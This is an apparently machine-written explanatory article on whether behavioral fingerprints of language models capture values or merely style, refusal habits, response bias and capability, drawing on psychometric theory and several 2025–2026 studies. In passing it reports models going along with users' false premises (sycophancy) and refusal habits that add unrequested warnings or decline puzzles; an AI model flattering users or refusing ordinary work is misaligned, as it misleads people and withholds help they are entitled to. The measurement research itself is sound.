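# Can behavioral fingerprints separate a model's values from its style and capabilities?

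## What a behavioral fingerprint measures

A behavioral fingerprint is a pattern in a large language model's outputs that is stable enough to distinguish that model from others. Researchers look for these patterns in models' responses to questionnaires, moral dilemmas and ordinary requests for advice. Many then convert the pattern into a value profile, a set of scores said to show how strongly the model favors values such as caution, honesty or warmth. Whether the scores show this is in dispute.

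Suppose a user tells two models that she plans to put all her savings into opening a restaurant, and asks what they think. The first replies with five paragraphs on failure rates, leases and months without income. The second says it sounds like a great idea. An evaluator who grades both answers for caution will score the first model higher, and may conclude that it values caution more.

The difference may reflect the models' values, but it may have other causes. The first model may write long answers to everything, and a long answer about a restaurant will eventually mention the risks. Or its developer may have trained it to add warnings whenever money comes up, regardless of the danger. The second model may have failed to notice that the plan leaves the user with nothing to live on, or been unable to do the arithmetic. A weak model that misses a risk can give the same short yes as a bold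 model that accepts it.

*Claude's values across models and languages*, Anthropic's large study of real conversations from July 2026, found that the company's Opus 4.7 model often warned users of risks unprompted, while its Sonnet 4.6 model more often affirmed their ideas. Opus 4.7 leaned toward caution by 0.24 standard deviations and toward depth (as opposed to brevity) by 0.23. Sonnet 4.6 leaned toward deference and toward brevity by 0.14 each. Anthropic adjusted for the task, the topic and the values that users expressed, so it is unlikely that Opus 4.7 was more cautious merely because it got riskier questions. But the adjustment does not show whether its caution and its long explanations are two tendencies or one.

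### Values and their lookalikes

A capability is what a model can do when it tries, and evaluators score it as success on tasks. A propensity is what a model tends to do among the things it can do. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) adds a formal distinction, in which more capability never hurts on a task but a propensity can be too weak or too strong. Its example is a choice between a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The expected payoffs are $10, $15 and $5, so a reckless agent goes wrong by taking the long shot and a timid one by taking the sure thing. According to a summary by CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, the EU's code of practice for AI requires developers to examine propensities, such as a tendency to hallucinate, as a source of risk beyond capabilities.

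A model's value is a disposition to favor some outcomes or considerations over others across situations and wordings. Evaluators rely on the model's outputs as evidence, and a claim about a disposition is a claim about what those outputs would favor if, for example, the plan were for a loan instead of a restaurant, or the user had asked in another tone. Calling the disposition a value does not imply that the model has feelings or experiences, and these measurements are not evidence either way.

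Style covers an answer's length, layout, tone and stock phrases. A refusal habit is a tendency to decline, hedge or add a warning when a request has certain features. Like values, both are propensities. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues define propensities to include biases, stylistic preferences, personality-like traits and value alignment. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists ten human values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz next to extraversion and risk aversion. An evaluator who has removed ability from a score is therefore left with a mixture of tendencies, at most one of which is the value.

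Values are not always easy to separate from style and habit. Brevity might express respect for the user's time, and a developer may have used a refusal habit to instill a concern about harm. Still, these dispositions produce different behavior when circumstances change. A model that values caution should warn more as the danger grows, and should keep its most important warning when the user allows it only twenty words. A model that is merely wordy will probably drop the warning under that limit, and a model with a crude refusal habit will issue one even when only a trivial sum is at stake.

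*Values in the Wild*, by Huang, Durmus and colleagues, defines a value more loosely, as any normative consideration that appears to influence a response to a subjective question. It identifies these values from observable responses. In about 308,000 conversations with Claude models, the most common values by this definition included clarity (16.6% of conversations), thoroughness (14.3%) and technical excellence (6.1%). This is a reasonable way to catalog what answers display, but a clear and thorough answer may reflect writing habits or skill more than anything the model favors across situations.

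### A score as a sum

A rough way to picture the problem is to write the observed score as a sum:

observed score = value + response bias + style + refusal policy + capability + noise

Response bias is a tendency to answer toward one end of a scale, or to pick one labeled option, regardless of the item's content. A model that leans toward high numbers will agree strongly that it warns people about risks, and will agree just as strongly with many other statements. Noise is chance variation from one run to the next. The other terms come from the restaurant case. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (Shao, Tao and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar list for questionnaire scores, and adds the framing of the prompt and a model's uncertainty about whether an item written for humans applies to it.

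One score gives one equation with six unknowns. Suppose one model scores 8 out of 10 for caution and another scores 5. The gap of 3 is equally consistent with a difference of 3 in value alone and with a difference of 2 in style, 1 in refusal policy, and none in value. Repeating the test and averaging the results reduces the noise but doesn't change the other five terms. Adding more questions of the same kind does no better, because each one carries the same bias.

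A second measurement helps when the unwanted term changes and the value does not, or the reverse. Psychologists have long used item keying to do this for response bias. Agreement indicates more of the trait on a forward-keyed item and less on a reverse-keyed one. For neuroticism, "I worry about things" is forward-keyed and "I keep my cool" is reverse-keyed. A worrier agrees with the first and disagrees with the second, while a respondent who simply tends to agree accepts both. Keying addresses only response bias, so style, refusals and ability each need their own contrast.

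The sum is a simplification because its terms also interact. A refusal can leave no answer from which to infer a value. A lack of ability can also hide a model's values. If a model fails to identify the risk in the restaurant plan, its response gives no evidence of how it would have weighed that risk.

### Why a consistent score can still be wrong

A value is a latent trait, which means researchers can't observe it directly and instead infer it from many observed answers. The theory of psychological testing has two standards for judging that inference.

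Reliability is the consistency of a measurement. One form of it is agreement between repeated administrations of the same test. Another is internal consistency, the degree to which items on one scale rise and fall together across respondents, and the usual index for this is Cronbach's alpha. In its standardized form,

α = k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r)

where k is the number of items and r is the average correlation between pairs of items. Ten items with an average correlation of 0.3 give an alpha of 0.81, which most researchers would accept as good.

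Alpha rises when items move together, whether the cause is a shared trait or a shared bias. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, gave personality and risk-preference tests to 56 models. On scales where all or nearly all the items pointed the same way, alpha was 0.85 to 0.96. On scales that balanced forward and reverse items, the average correlation between items was near zero and alpha was negative. Five of the models gave the same number to every item of a 300-item personality inventory, so their answers were completely consistent but revealed almost nothing about personality.

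Validity concerns whether a score means what its user takes it to mean. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) distinguishes random error, which harms reliability, from systematic error, which harms validity. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) restates the psychometrician Samuel Messick's point that validity is a property of how a score is interpreted, not of the test itself. The same score can therefore support the claim "this model warns more often when it gives advice" but not the claim "this model values caution." The second claim can fail because scores differ for reasons other than the attribute of interest, which Messick called construct-irrelevant variance. A factor that causes such differences is more generally called a confound.

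Researchers test a measure's validity in several ways. Convergent validity means that different measures of the same attribute agree. Discriminant validity means that measures of different attributes do not agree too closely. Criterion validity means that the score matches something outside the test that the attribute should affect. For AI systems, *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) stresses the prediction of performance in real deployment. A caution score with all three kinds of validity would match how often the model warns people in conversation, would not simply track answer length or mathematical skill, and would predict whether a model with access to a user's bank account checks before making an irreversible transfer.

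Two tests may agree because they share a method, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems that they measure the same thing. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compares how 56 benchmarks rank 53 models. A shared scoring format predicted similar rankings more strongly (coefficient 0.275) than a shared concept did (0.138). The accuracy score of BBQ, a widely reported test of social bias, ranked models more like reasoning tests did than like other bias tests did. This is a failure of discriminant validity, which repeating the test would not have revealed.

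A behavioral fingerprint still has to be reliable. Shao and colleagues gave nine models seven questionnaires in Chinese and English, five times in each language, and the answers were repeatable enough to identify which model had produced them. They warn against reading the profiles as internal psychological states. Kriegmair and Wulff (2026) similarly argue in *Machine individuality* that telling models apart does not show whether they judge situations differently or only have different response habits.

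### One profile with everything in it

The confusion is easiest to see in a study that called its output a "behavioral fingerprint." *Behavioral Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (Pei, Zhen and colleagues, 2025) gave 21 prompts to 18 models. An LLM judge, a language model that scores another model's outputs, graded the answers against written rubrics. The judge was Claude Opus 4.1, which was also one of the 18 models tested. Some prompts called for reasoning about invented laws of physics or chains of cause and effect. Others tested for sycophancy, meaning going along with a user's false premise, or for consistency between two wordings of one question. The study used four more to assign each model a personality type modeled on the Myers-Briggs Type Indicator, a questionnaire that sorts people into sixteen types. It presented the results as a radar chart and a short character sketch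 for each model.

The large models reasoned about equally well, often with perfect scores, but their scores for resisting sycophancy ranged from 1.00 for Claude Opus 4.1 and Llama 3.1 405B down to 0.25 for Grok 4. Pei and colleagues conclude that a model's way of interacting is a direct result of its developer's alignment strategy and does not emerge from scale or reasoning power. The evidence does not support so strong a claim, because the study did not vary or compare training methods. The sycophancy score also rests on only two prompts, one about a flight over a flat Earth and one about the Eiffel Tower as a watchtower in the Franco-Prussian War. Each answer earned up to two points, so losing one point lowers the score from 1.00 to 0.75. The second prompt also tests knowledge, because a model can correct the premise only if it knows that the tower was built after the war. Grok 4 is unlikely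 to lack that knowledge, so its low score probably does reflect a propensity, but for the smaller models it is harder to tell.

Refusals affect both the reasoning score and the personality type in the profile. A model that declined a physics puzzle got zero for reasoning, the same score as for an irrelevant answer. Declining to choose in a dilemma about a self-driving car moved a model toward the "Feeling" type.

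The personality types depend even more on style. A model counted as extraverted if it explained a technical term at length and with analogies, and as introverted if it was concise. It counted as "Sensing" if it answered a request for the key events of the Apollo 11 mission with a chronological list of facts, and all 18 models did. Seventeen counted as "Judging" because they answered a request for a three-day travel plan with a day-by-day itinerary. Pei and colleagues suggest that training rewards clear and decisive answers and so produces a default persona. A simpler explanation is that the models followed the prompts.

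The judge also wrote the character sketches, and it made another error there. Claude and Llama both scored 1.00 on the sycophancy scale, but the judge described Claude as resistant to sycophancy and Llama as showing "maximum sycophancy."

Pei and colleagues call the types descriptive analogues rather than diagnoses, and a chart with separate axes is more informative than one overall grade. But several of the axes each measure a mixture of things, and the sketches present the whole profile as a character.

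### Three views of the profiles

Researchers who accept these points still disagree about what the profiles measure. Some think the profiles describe something real, because differences between models recur over many conversations and match what users notice. Anthropic argues this for its own models. Others think the profiles are mostly artefacts of measurement, as Meyer and colleagues conclude about tests borrowed from human psychology. A third group thinks existing profiles mix values with other things, but that better design can isolate the values. Kriegmair and Wulff take a step toward this by separating a model's reactions to particular items from its general habits of response.

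## The case that value profiles describe something real

AI developers train their models toward a written description of the character they want, so there is reason to expect value profiles even before measuring them. Anthropic's constitution describes the values and behavior it wants from its Claude models. According to Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026), the document is a crucial part of training and directly shapes how Claude behaves. OpenAI trains its models to comply with a similar document, its Model Spec. If such training works even partly, models from different developers should favor somewhat different things, and a developer that changes its training should get a model with a somewhat different profile.

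A developer's intentions are weak evidence by themselves. Anthropic says in *Claude's Constitution* that training is difficult and that Claude might not always live up to the document's ideals. Defenders of the profiles therefore also rely on evidence that the differences between models recur and match what users notice. They claim that the value term in the previous section's sum differs enough between models to show up in the total, even if the other terms aren't zero.

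### Anthropic's value axes

Anthropic's July 2026 study, the source of the figures for Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 above, offers the most direct support for this view. Its list of values comes from *Values in the Wild*, the 2025 study by Huang and colleagues. They took 700,000 conversations from one week in February 2025 and kept the 44% in which Claude's answer depended more on judgment than on facts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then named the values in each conversation with short labels of its own choosing, producing 3,307 different labels. Human reviewers found that the labels fit the conversations 98.8% of the time. That is good evidence that the labels describe the text, though the reviewers could not check anything beyond it.

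Some of these values appeared at fairly steady rates whatever the user was doing, with transparency, helpfulness and thoroughness varying least. Huang and colleagues connect this to Schwartz's view that true values transcend particular situations. A real disposition should show this kind of stability, but a habit of writing thorough answers would be just as stable.

For the 2026 study, Anthropic turned this list into a profile in six steps:

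1. Researchers grouped the 3,307 labels by hand into 339 broader values.
2. They sampled 309,815 conversations in which a user had given Claude a subjective task. The sample drew equally on three models (Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7) and on the 20 most common languages on Claude.ai, with roughly 5,000 conversations for each pairing of model and language.
3. A Claude model marked each of the 339 values as present or absent in Claude's side of each conversation. It also recorded the task, the topic and the values that the user expressed.
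4. The researchers adjusted statistically for task, topic and user values.
5. They applied dimensionality reduction, a technique that looks for labels that tend to occur together and compresses them into a few axes.
6. They averaged the positions of all conversations for each model, and then for each language.

The method therefore reduces each conversation's 339 yes-or-no marks to a position on four axes. On one axis, marks for encouragement and positive framing move Claude's answer toward Warmth, while marks for accuracy and transparency move it toward Rigor. The table gives the main results, with each model's distance from the overall average in standard deviations (σ) where Anthropic reports it.

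| Axis | Typical values at each end | Models | Languages at the extremes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deference vs. Caution | accommodation, adaptability / responsible guidance, harm reduction | Sonnet 4.6 (0.14σ) and Opus 4.6 (0.09σ) toward Deference; Opus 4.7 (0.24σ) toward Caution | Arabic / English |
| Warmth vs. Rigor | positive framing, encouragement / accuracy, transparency | Sonnet 4.6 (0.17σ) toward Warmth; Opus 4.6 (0.10σ) and Opus 4.7 toward Rigor | Hindi and Arabic / English and Russian |
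| Depth vs. Brevity | nuance, critical thinking / brevity, compliance | Opus 4.7 (0.23σ) toward Depth; Sonnet 4.6 (0.14σ) and Opus 4.6 (0.08σ) toward Brevity | English / Arabic |
| Candor vs. Execution | honesty, intellectual humility / results orientation, optimization | Opus 4.7 toward Candor; Opus 4.6 toward Execution | Dutch / Indonesian |

Chance does not plausibly explain the differences between models. Each model's average is based on about 103,000 conversations. If we treat these as independent, random variation would typically move an average by about 0.003 standard deviations, and the largest shift is about eighty times that. The differences also correspond to recognizable behavior. Opus 4.7 more often pushed back on false assumptions and admitted its own errors, Sonnet 4.6 joked and mirrored the user's tone, and Opus 4.6 kept to what the user asked for.

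The four axes capture 15% of the variation between conversations. The Decoder's *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian*, a news report on the study, specifies that this is 15% of what remained after the adjustments for task, topic and user values. A model's position on the four axes therefore leaves out most of what varies in its answers. But the labels clearly cluster, because any four axes would capture only about 1% if the 339 labels were unrelated and varied equally.

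It is less clear what the clusters represent. Anthropic reports that a small set of values drives each axis and that these sets overlap. Accommodation and respect for preferences, for example, are among the strongest contributors to both Deference and Brevity. The Decoder adds that Depth and Brevity could appear together in one conversation, as could Candor and Execution, so the ends of these two axes are not true opposites. Anthropic does not list response length among its controls, so it remains open whether Depth versus Brevity reflects a value or only a style.

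The language results also complicate the case. After the same adjustments, the same three models leaned toward warmth in Hindi and toward rigor in Russian. Anthropic notes that the same business plan could seem stronger or weaker to its author depending on whether she asked Claude about it in Hindi or in Russian. It suggests that training data may be scarcer or of a different kind in some languages, or that Claude may be following each language's conversational norms. If norms are the reason, some of what the labeler marks as warmth is politeness, and so could be some of the warmth that distinguishes Sonnet 4.6 in every language.

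Anthropic thinks character training is probably one cause of the differences between its models, but it has not yet traced any shift to a training decision. It proposes changing a model's training or instructions and checking whether the profile changes as expected. A positive result would strengthen the case considerably, because the link between the constitution and the profiles is currently plausible but not demonstrated.

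### Making models choose

In ordinary conversation a model rarely has to choose between values, because an answer can be both warm and accurate. Different models also get different users, and statistical adjustment may not remove all the resulting differences. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) avoided both problems by giving twelve models the same requests, written so that two values conflicted.

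The researchers drew 150,000 random pairs of values from the list of 3,307. They used three models, two from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, to write a user request around each pair, plus variants in which the user already leaned toward one side. More than 410,000 requests remained after filtering, and the main analysis covers a varied subset of about 300,000. In one request, a user about to address a board asks for a punchy paragraph promising that a move to the cloud will definitely halve IT costs, with no caveats. In another, an internet company asks whether to charge poor rural communities less than wealthy urban ones. Claude Opus 4's response strongly favored the lower price on grounds of equity, while the response from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 emphasized profitability.

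Zhang and colleagues found that asking a judge model directly for a score often gave unreliable numbers, so they split the job in two. Claude 4 Opus first wrote a range of possible answers to each request, from 0 (strongly opposing a value) to 6 (strongly favoring it). It then matched each model's actual answer to the closest point on that range. Every request has two values, v1 and v2, and the disagreement on a request x among a set of models M is the larger of two standard deviations:

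D(x, M) = max over v in {v1, v2} of STD(scores of the models in M for v)

If six of the twelve models score 5 for equity and the other six score 2, the mean is 3.5, every model is 1.5 points away from it, and the standard deviation is 1.5. Zhang and colleagues set 1.5 as the threshold for high disagreement. Whenever the standard deviation is at least that large, at least two models are three or more points apart.

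At least one pair of models differed significantly on more than 220,000 of the requests, and most of the models diverged widely on more than 70,000. Some differences corresponded to the developer. Claude models put more weight on ethical responsibility and intellectual integrity, OpenAI's models on efficiency, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro on emotional depth. The paper groups xAI's Grok 4 with OpenAI's models on efficiency, while a blog post by Zhang and colleagues groups it with Gemini on emotional depth. It could lean toward both. For business effectiveness, personal growth and social equity, the pattern was mixed even among models from the same developer.

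This is better evidence than the conversation data in one respect, because all twelve models answered identical requests, so differences in who was asking cannot explain the results. Models from the same developer also resemble each other, as we would expect if training instills a character.

However, the method probably exaggerates the differences. Zhang and colleagues computed these priorities only on requests they had selected for high disagreement, and they asked the judge to name the values that each model expressed distinctively, so the judge would tend to report contrasts. The judge was also a Claude model, working from a list of values found in Claude's own conversations, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge both as possible sources of bias. A value that is common in Grok's answers but rare in Claude's could be missing from the list.

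Zhang and colleagues make the more damaging observation that when principles conflicted, the models generally seemed to take arbitrary positions, with little sign of intention or consistency. If a model favors equity in one pricing question and profit in the next for no apparent reason, its average position on equity summarizes many choices and may not correspond to any disposition. That average can still differ reliably between two models, but it would be a poor guide to what either model will do next.

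The study also bears on whether written specifications shape behavior. Zhang and colleagues had three judge models check the answers of five OpenAI models against OpenAI's Model Spec. All five models fell short on 9.7% of the requests with high disagreement, but on only 0.7% of those with low disagreement. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to contradictions in the document, which they say produce conflicting training signals that different models end up resolving differently. That is consistent with the idea that a clear specification produces uniform behavior. But a hard request could cause both disagreement and violations even if the document had no contradictions, and the judges agreed only moderately about what counted as a violation (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.42, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Zhang and colleagues also accept that other parts of a model's development, including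 its initial training data, probably contributed to the differences.

Differences between developers also appear when models act as agents. In *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026) put five models in seven settings where they worked with or on other models. Claude Opus 4.8 was the most likely to support a subordinate model that expressed distress and to build protections for other models into its experiments on them. These are differences in what the models did, so tone alone cannot explain them. Cassel and colleagues still call this regard for welfare only "apparent", because they can't easily determine whether concern for the other model caused the behavior.

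### Support from personality tests

Questionnaires have a practical advantage over conversation data because psychologists already have methods for checking whether a test works. *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues, 2023) applied those methods to language models. The final version, which covers 18 models, appeared in Nature Machine Intelligence in 2025 as *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits*. The tests measure the "Big Five" traits of extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness. These traits are not values, but if a questionnaire can measure a model's traits properly, it might measure its values too.

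Checking a test requires many respondents, and a single model is only one. Serapio-García and colleagues got around this by placing short descriptions of people in front of the test items and varying the wording of the instructions. Each combination of description and wording served as one simulated respondent. They could then run the standard checks:

- For reliability, they computed Cronbach's alpha and related indices.
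- For convergent validity, they gave the same simulated respondents a 300-item inventory and a much shorter Big Five test, and checked that the scores agreed.
- For discriminant validity, they checked that extraversion on one test matched extraversion on the other more closely than it matched, say, conscientiousness.
- For criterion validity, they compared the traits with scores on other questionnaires to which psychologists would expect them to relate, such as neuroticism with negative emotion.

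Larger models, and models trained to follow instructions, did better on these checks. Small models without such training often gave answers too incoherent to score meaningfully.

Serapio-García and colleagues then tried to change the scores. They wrote persona prompts from adjectives associated with each trait, graded in nine steps with qualifiers such as "a bit" and "extremely". A model told to be extremely talkative and energetic scored higher on extraversion than one told to be a bit talkative and energetic. The same prompts also changed the social media posts a model wrote in character. Software that estimates people's personality from their writing gave estimates for these posts that rose and fell with the questionnaire scores. The scores were therefore related to the model's behavior outside the test, a link that many questionnaire studies of language models can't show.

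These results support the realist view less than they first appear to. The variation among the simulated respondents came largely from the descriptions in the prompts, so the checks show that a model can portray a given person coherently across two questionnaires, which it could do without resembling that person. The link between scores and posts has the same weakness, since the same persona prompt produced both. To learn whether the test measures a model's own character, researchers would need to show that the model's scores without a persona predict its behavior without one.

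Prompts changed the scores easily, which can support either side. It suggests that the questionnaire detects real changes in behavior, but also that a profile belongs to a model together with its prompt, and that adding one sentence to the prompt could produce a different profile. In *‘Personality test’ shows AI chatbots mimic human traits*, from St John's College, Cambridge, Serapio-García points out that models reliably change how they mimic personality depending on the user, and regards this as a concern for safety and regulation. A defender of the profiles can reply that a default character matters even if it is easy to override, because many users never try. This seems right, but such a default is narrower than a value that holds across situations.

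Some researchers who think the profiles are real distrust questionnaires. Huang and colleagues argue that a model's extraversion score is unlikely to be meaningful for understanding its behavior, because tests built for human minds may not fit systems that respond in systematically different ways from people. Response bias is another reason to doubt questionnaire results. The case that the profiles are real is probably stronger if it rests on conversations and forced choices.

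### What users notice, and who assigns the labels

Anthropic's remaining argument is that its axes match people's impressions of the models, which it takes to suggest that its labeling tracks something real about how they behave. Users of Claude.ai have commented that Opus 4.7 hedges more than other models. Anthropic's staff describe Opus 4.7 as relatively transparent and humble, and the company called Sonnet 4.6 warm in its launch announcement.

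This is persuasive evidence against the axes being an arbitrary product of the clustering, since arbitrary axes would be unlikely to match what people say about the models. But it doesn't separate values from tone, because users notice tone too. Suppose Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 both advise a user to turn down a job, for the same reasons, but Sonnet 4.6 adds a joke and some encouragement. The user will find Sonnet 4.6 warmer, and the labeler will mark warmth as present. They agree because they read the same words, even though both models gave the same weight to the user's salary, health and family.

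The impressions also aren't independent of the developer. The Decoder notes that the measured profiles largely match Anthropic's earlier descriptions of its own models. Staff know what character they were aiming for, and users may have read the announcements. It would be more informative to have people describe answers without knowing which model wrote them, and better still to keep the tone of the answers constant.

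A separate worry is the labeler, which The Decoder reports was Sonnet 4.6, one of the three models in the study. If Sonnet 4.6 labels answers as helpful too often, the error inflates all three profiles about equally and mostly cancels when we compare them. The comparison suffers only if it labels its own answers differently from those of the Opus models. It might treat its usual warmth as neutral and fail to mark it, making the measured gap too small, or mark its own phrasing as warm too often, making the gap too large. Anthropic reviewed labels by hand and tested the labeler on 800 conversations translated into eight languages, but the translation test mainly addresses bias between languages. Huang and colleagues, who also used Claude to label Claude, suggest that a related model may be more accurate because it better understands the principles behind the answers. That is possible, and having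 another developer's model relabel a few thousand conversations would be a fairly easy way to check.

Critics might also object that the shifts are too small to matter. Anthropic calls them small relative to the variation across conversations. On the axis from Deference to Caution, Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 are 0.38 standard deviations apart. If positions follow a bell curve with the same spread for both models, a randomly chosen Opus 4.7 conversation is more cautious than a randomly chosen Sonnet 4.6 conversation about 61% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. The choice of model accounts for only about 3% of the variation along this axis, so a user comparing one answer from each could easily conclude that Sonnet 4.6 is the more cautious model.

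The same gap is harder to dismiss over many conversations, especially at the extremes. On the same assumptions, about 3.9% of Opus 4.7's conversations would fall more than two standard deviations toward Caution, compared with about 1.6% of Sonnet 4.6's. These figures are only illustrative, because real conversations may not follow a bell curve, but a developer that switched its users from Sonnet 4.6 to Opus 4.7 could more than double the number of very cautious answers they receive.

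## The case that the profiles are measurement artefacts

Serapio-García and colleagues found that personality tests can detect a character that a prompt assigns to a model. The tests do much worse when the prompt assigns no character, which is the condition needed to profile the model itself. Meyer and colleagues compared the default answers of 56 models and concluded that the differences come mostly from response bias, so the resulting profiles reflect the test more than the models.

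They tested 46 open-weight models, with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, and ten proprietary models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Alibaba and xAI. Each model counted as one respondent and took a 300-item Big Five inventory and a battery of risk-preference tests, which included questionnaires and choices between gambles. The researchers presented every item in a new chat and turned off random sampling. They counted each scale or task that measures a single trait as one instrument, which gave 5 instruments for personality and 24 for risk. For comparison, they used existing answers to the inventory from 20,993 people and to the risk battery from 1,507.

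### Separating trait from bias

The analysis relies on item keying. Meyer and colleagues write a respondent's answer to one item as

x = m + k(θ − m) + b + ε

Here m is the midpoint of the scale (3 on a 1-to-5 scale), θ is the trait, b is the response bias and ε is noise. The key k is +1 for a forward-keyed item and −1 for a reverse-keyed one. A neurotic respondent has a θ above 3, so she answers above 3 on "I worry about things" and below 3 on "I keep my cool." A positive b raises both answers.

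Averaging over many items removes most of the noise. If F is the mean answer to the forward items and R is the mean raw answer to the reverse items, then

F = θ + b

R = 2m − θ + b

Subtracting the second equation from the first cancels the bias, and adding them cancels the trait. This gives an estimate of each:

θ = m + (F − R)/2

b = (F + R)/2 − m

Suppose a model averages 4.2 on the forward items of an agreeableness scale and 3.4 on the reverse items. Its trait estimate is 3 + 0.8/2 = 3.4, and its bias is 3.8 − 3 = 0.8. A researcher who used only the forward items would report 4.2 and call the model agreeable. Another who used only the reverse items would subtract 3.4 from 6, get 2.6, and call it slightly disagreeable. The two scores differ by 1.6, twice the bias, and neither researcher would see anything wrong with the data.

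The same equations show what drives the differences across a whole group of respondents. If respondents differ mainly in the trait, those with high forward means will have low reverse means, and the correlation between F and R will be negative. If they differ mainly in bias, both means will rise and fall together, and the correlation will be positive. Formally, when trait and bias are independent,

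Cov(F, R) = Var(b) − Var(θ)

With enough items to make noise negligible, bias accounts for (1 + ρ)/2 of the variance between respondents, where ρ is the correlation between F and R. If ρ is −1, all the differences between respondents come from the trait, and if it is +1, they all come from bias.

The derivation assumes that bias shifts forward and reverse items equally. *Measuring single constructs by single items*, a paper on human personality scales, calls this improbable, partly because reverse items often contain a negation. Language models also handle negation unreliably. But when Meyer and colleagues left out the negated reverse items, the correlations changed by at most 0.08, so negation is unlikely to explain their results.

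### People differ in trait, models in bias

For all five personality traits, the correlation was negative among people and positive among models.

| Trait | All 56 models | 51 models that varied their answers | 20,993 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | +0.73 | +0.63 | −0.73 |
| Conscientiousness | +0.64 | +0.57 | −0.74 |
| Extraversion | +0.81 | +0.74 | −0.75 |
| Agreeableness | +0.61 | +0.55 | −0.69 |
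| Neuroticism | +0.68 | +0.59 | −0.82 |

Bias therefore accounts for 81–90% of the variance between models, compared with 9–16% between people. The middle column leaves out the five models that gave the same number to every item. Applying the formula to those figures still gives a bias share of roughly 78–87%, so those five models do not explain the result.

The panel's composition matters more. Most of the 56 models are open-weight, and about half of those have 7.5 billion parameters or fewer, whereas people mostly want profiles of the large proprietary models they use. Among the open-weight models, larger ones were only slightly less biased (correlations between size and bias of −0.14 to −0.25, none significant). The ten proprietary models did better, with typical bias that matched the human median on agreeableness and conscientiousness and was about double it on openness and extraversion.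 Among these ten, the correlation between forward and reverse means was weaker but still positive, though ten models are too few to estimate it well.

Meyer and colleagues also compare the models with the average human, who scores 0.09 on their bias index, compared with 0.23 for proprietary models and 0.48 for open-weight ones. This comparison is probably too harsh on the models, because averaging thousands of people not only removes noise but also cancels the biases of individuals who lean in opposite directions. Comparing the models with the human median seems fairer, and by that standard the best models answer some personality scales about as well as an ordinary person does. The 81–90% figure is strong evidence about the panel as a whole but weaker evidence about any particular frontier model.

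The bias is also not simply acquiescence, the human tendency to agree with whatever a questionnaire proposes, because some models leaned toward the top of the scale and others toward the bottom. In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, Braun (2025) tested five models on questions about legal texts. When he replaced a choice between two named options with a yes/no question, such as whether a contract clause was valid, every model chose the "no" side more often in English, by 31% to 203%. He then asked whether the models *disagreed* that the clause was valid, which reverses the meaning of "no." Four of the five still answered "no" more often than they had chosen the second option in the neutral version. There was no clear pattern in German or Polish.

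Other studies also found no consistent human-like pattern. *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases? (2023)* found no model that matched people on all the survey biases it tested, and *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators (2026)* reports that some models strongly favor "yes" and others "no." An evaluator therefore has to estimate the bias for each model, rather than subtract the same amount of yea-saying from every profile.

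The source of these biases is unclear. Meyer and colleagues doubt that they come simply from training models to be agreeable, because such training should push all the models the same way. They find that each model's bias is fairly stable in direction and size, especially within one type of test. A response bias can therefore be part of a real behavioral fingerprint.

### Why the tests looked reliable

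A scale with only forward items can appear highly reliable even when the model is just biased toward high ratings, because a shared bias raises alpha as readily as a shared trait does. Reverse items correct for this because recoding turns high ratings on those items into low scores.

Meyer and colleagues define a test's response orthogonality as the proportion of items for which trait and bias point in opposite directions. A fully forward-keyed scale has none, and a scale with half its items reversed is fully orthogonal. Across the 29 instruments, the proportion of reversed items correlated at −0.95 with the average correlation between items. An evaluator could therefore predict about 90% of the variation in the tests' apparent consistency from their keying, without knowing what any of them measured. The corresponding correlation in people was −0.41.

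The arithmetic also explains the negative alphas reported earlier. Take a scale with five forward and five reverse items, and suppose bias alone drives the answers. After recoding, the 20 pairs of items with the same key correlate positively, and the 25 pairs with opposite keys correlate negatively by the same amount. The average correlation is therefore slightly below zero, which makes alpha negative. A real trait would make all 45 pairs correlate positively, as it does in people.

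The relationship held in all ten prompting conditions tested, with correlations between −0.83 and −0.95. The conditions included showing the model its earlier items, reversing the order of the answer options, and reading the model's probabilities for each answer instead of letting it write one. Splitting the panel into smaller and larger models made almost no difference.

Asking models to choose between gambles can have the same flaw as asking them to describe themselves. If the risky gamble is always option B, a model that prefers B looks like a risk-taker. A fair test puts the risky gamble under A in some problems and under B in others, and on such tests the models' consistency fell to zero or below, with an alpha of −0.52 on one task. Bias was also larger on the risk instruments as a group than on the personality instruments (0.51 against 0.30 on the same index). Meyer and colleagues suggest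 this may be because training data contains more about how people answer personality tests.

There is less evidence on tasks than on questionnaires, because only three of the 24 risk instruments in this analysis are tasks. In one of them, the position of the risky option also changed with whether the gamble involved gains or losses, so a model that takes risks to avoid losses but not to make gains could look as if it merely preferred one position. Still, the result shows that behavioral tests can be subject to response bias too.

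### Social desirability passes as a trait

Balanced keying exposes a model that agrees with everything, but not one that gives whichever answer sounds best. Such a model disagrees with "I worry about things" and agrees with "I keep my cool," as a calm respondent would. If it averages 1.5 on the forward neuroticism items and 4.5 on the reverse ones, the formulas give a trait score of 1.5 and a bias of zero.

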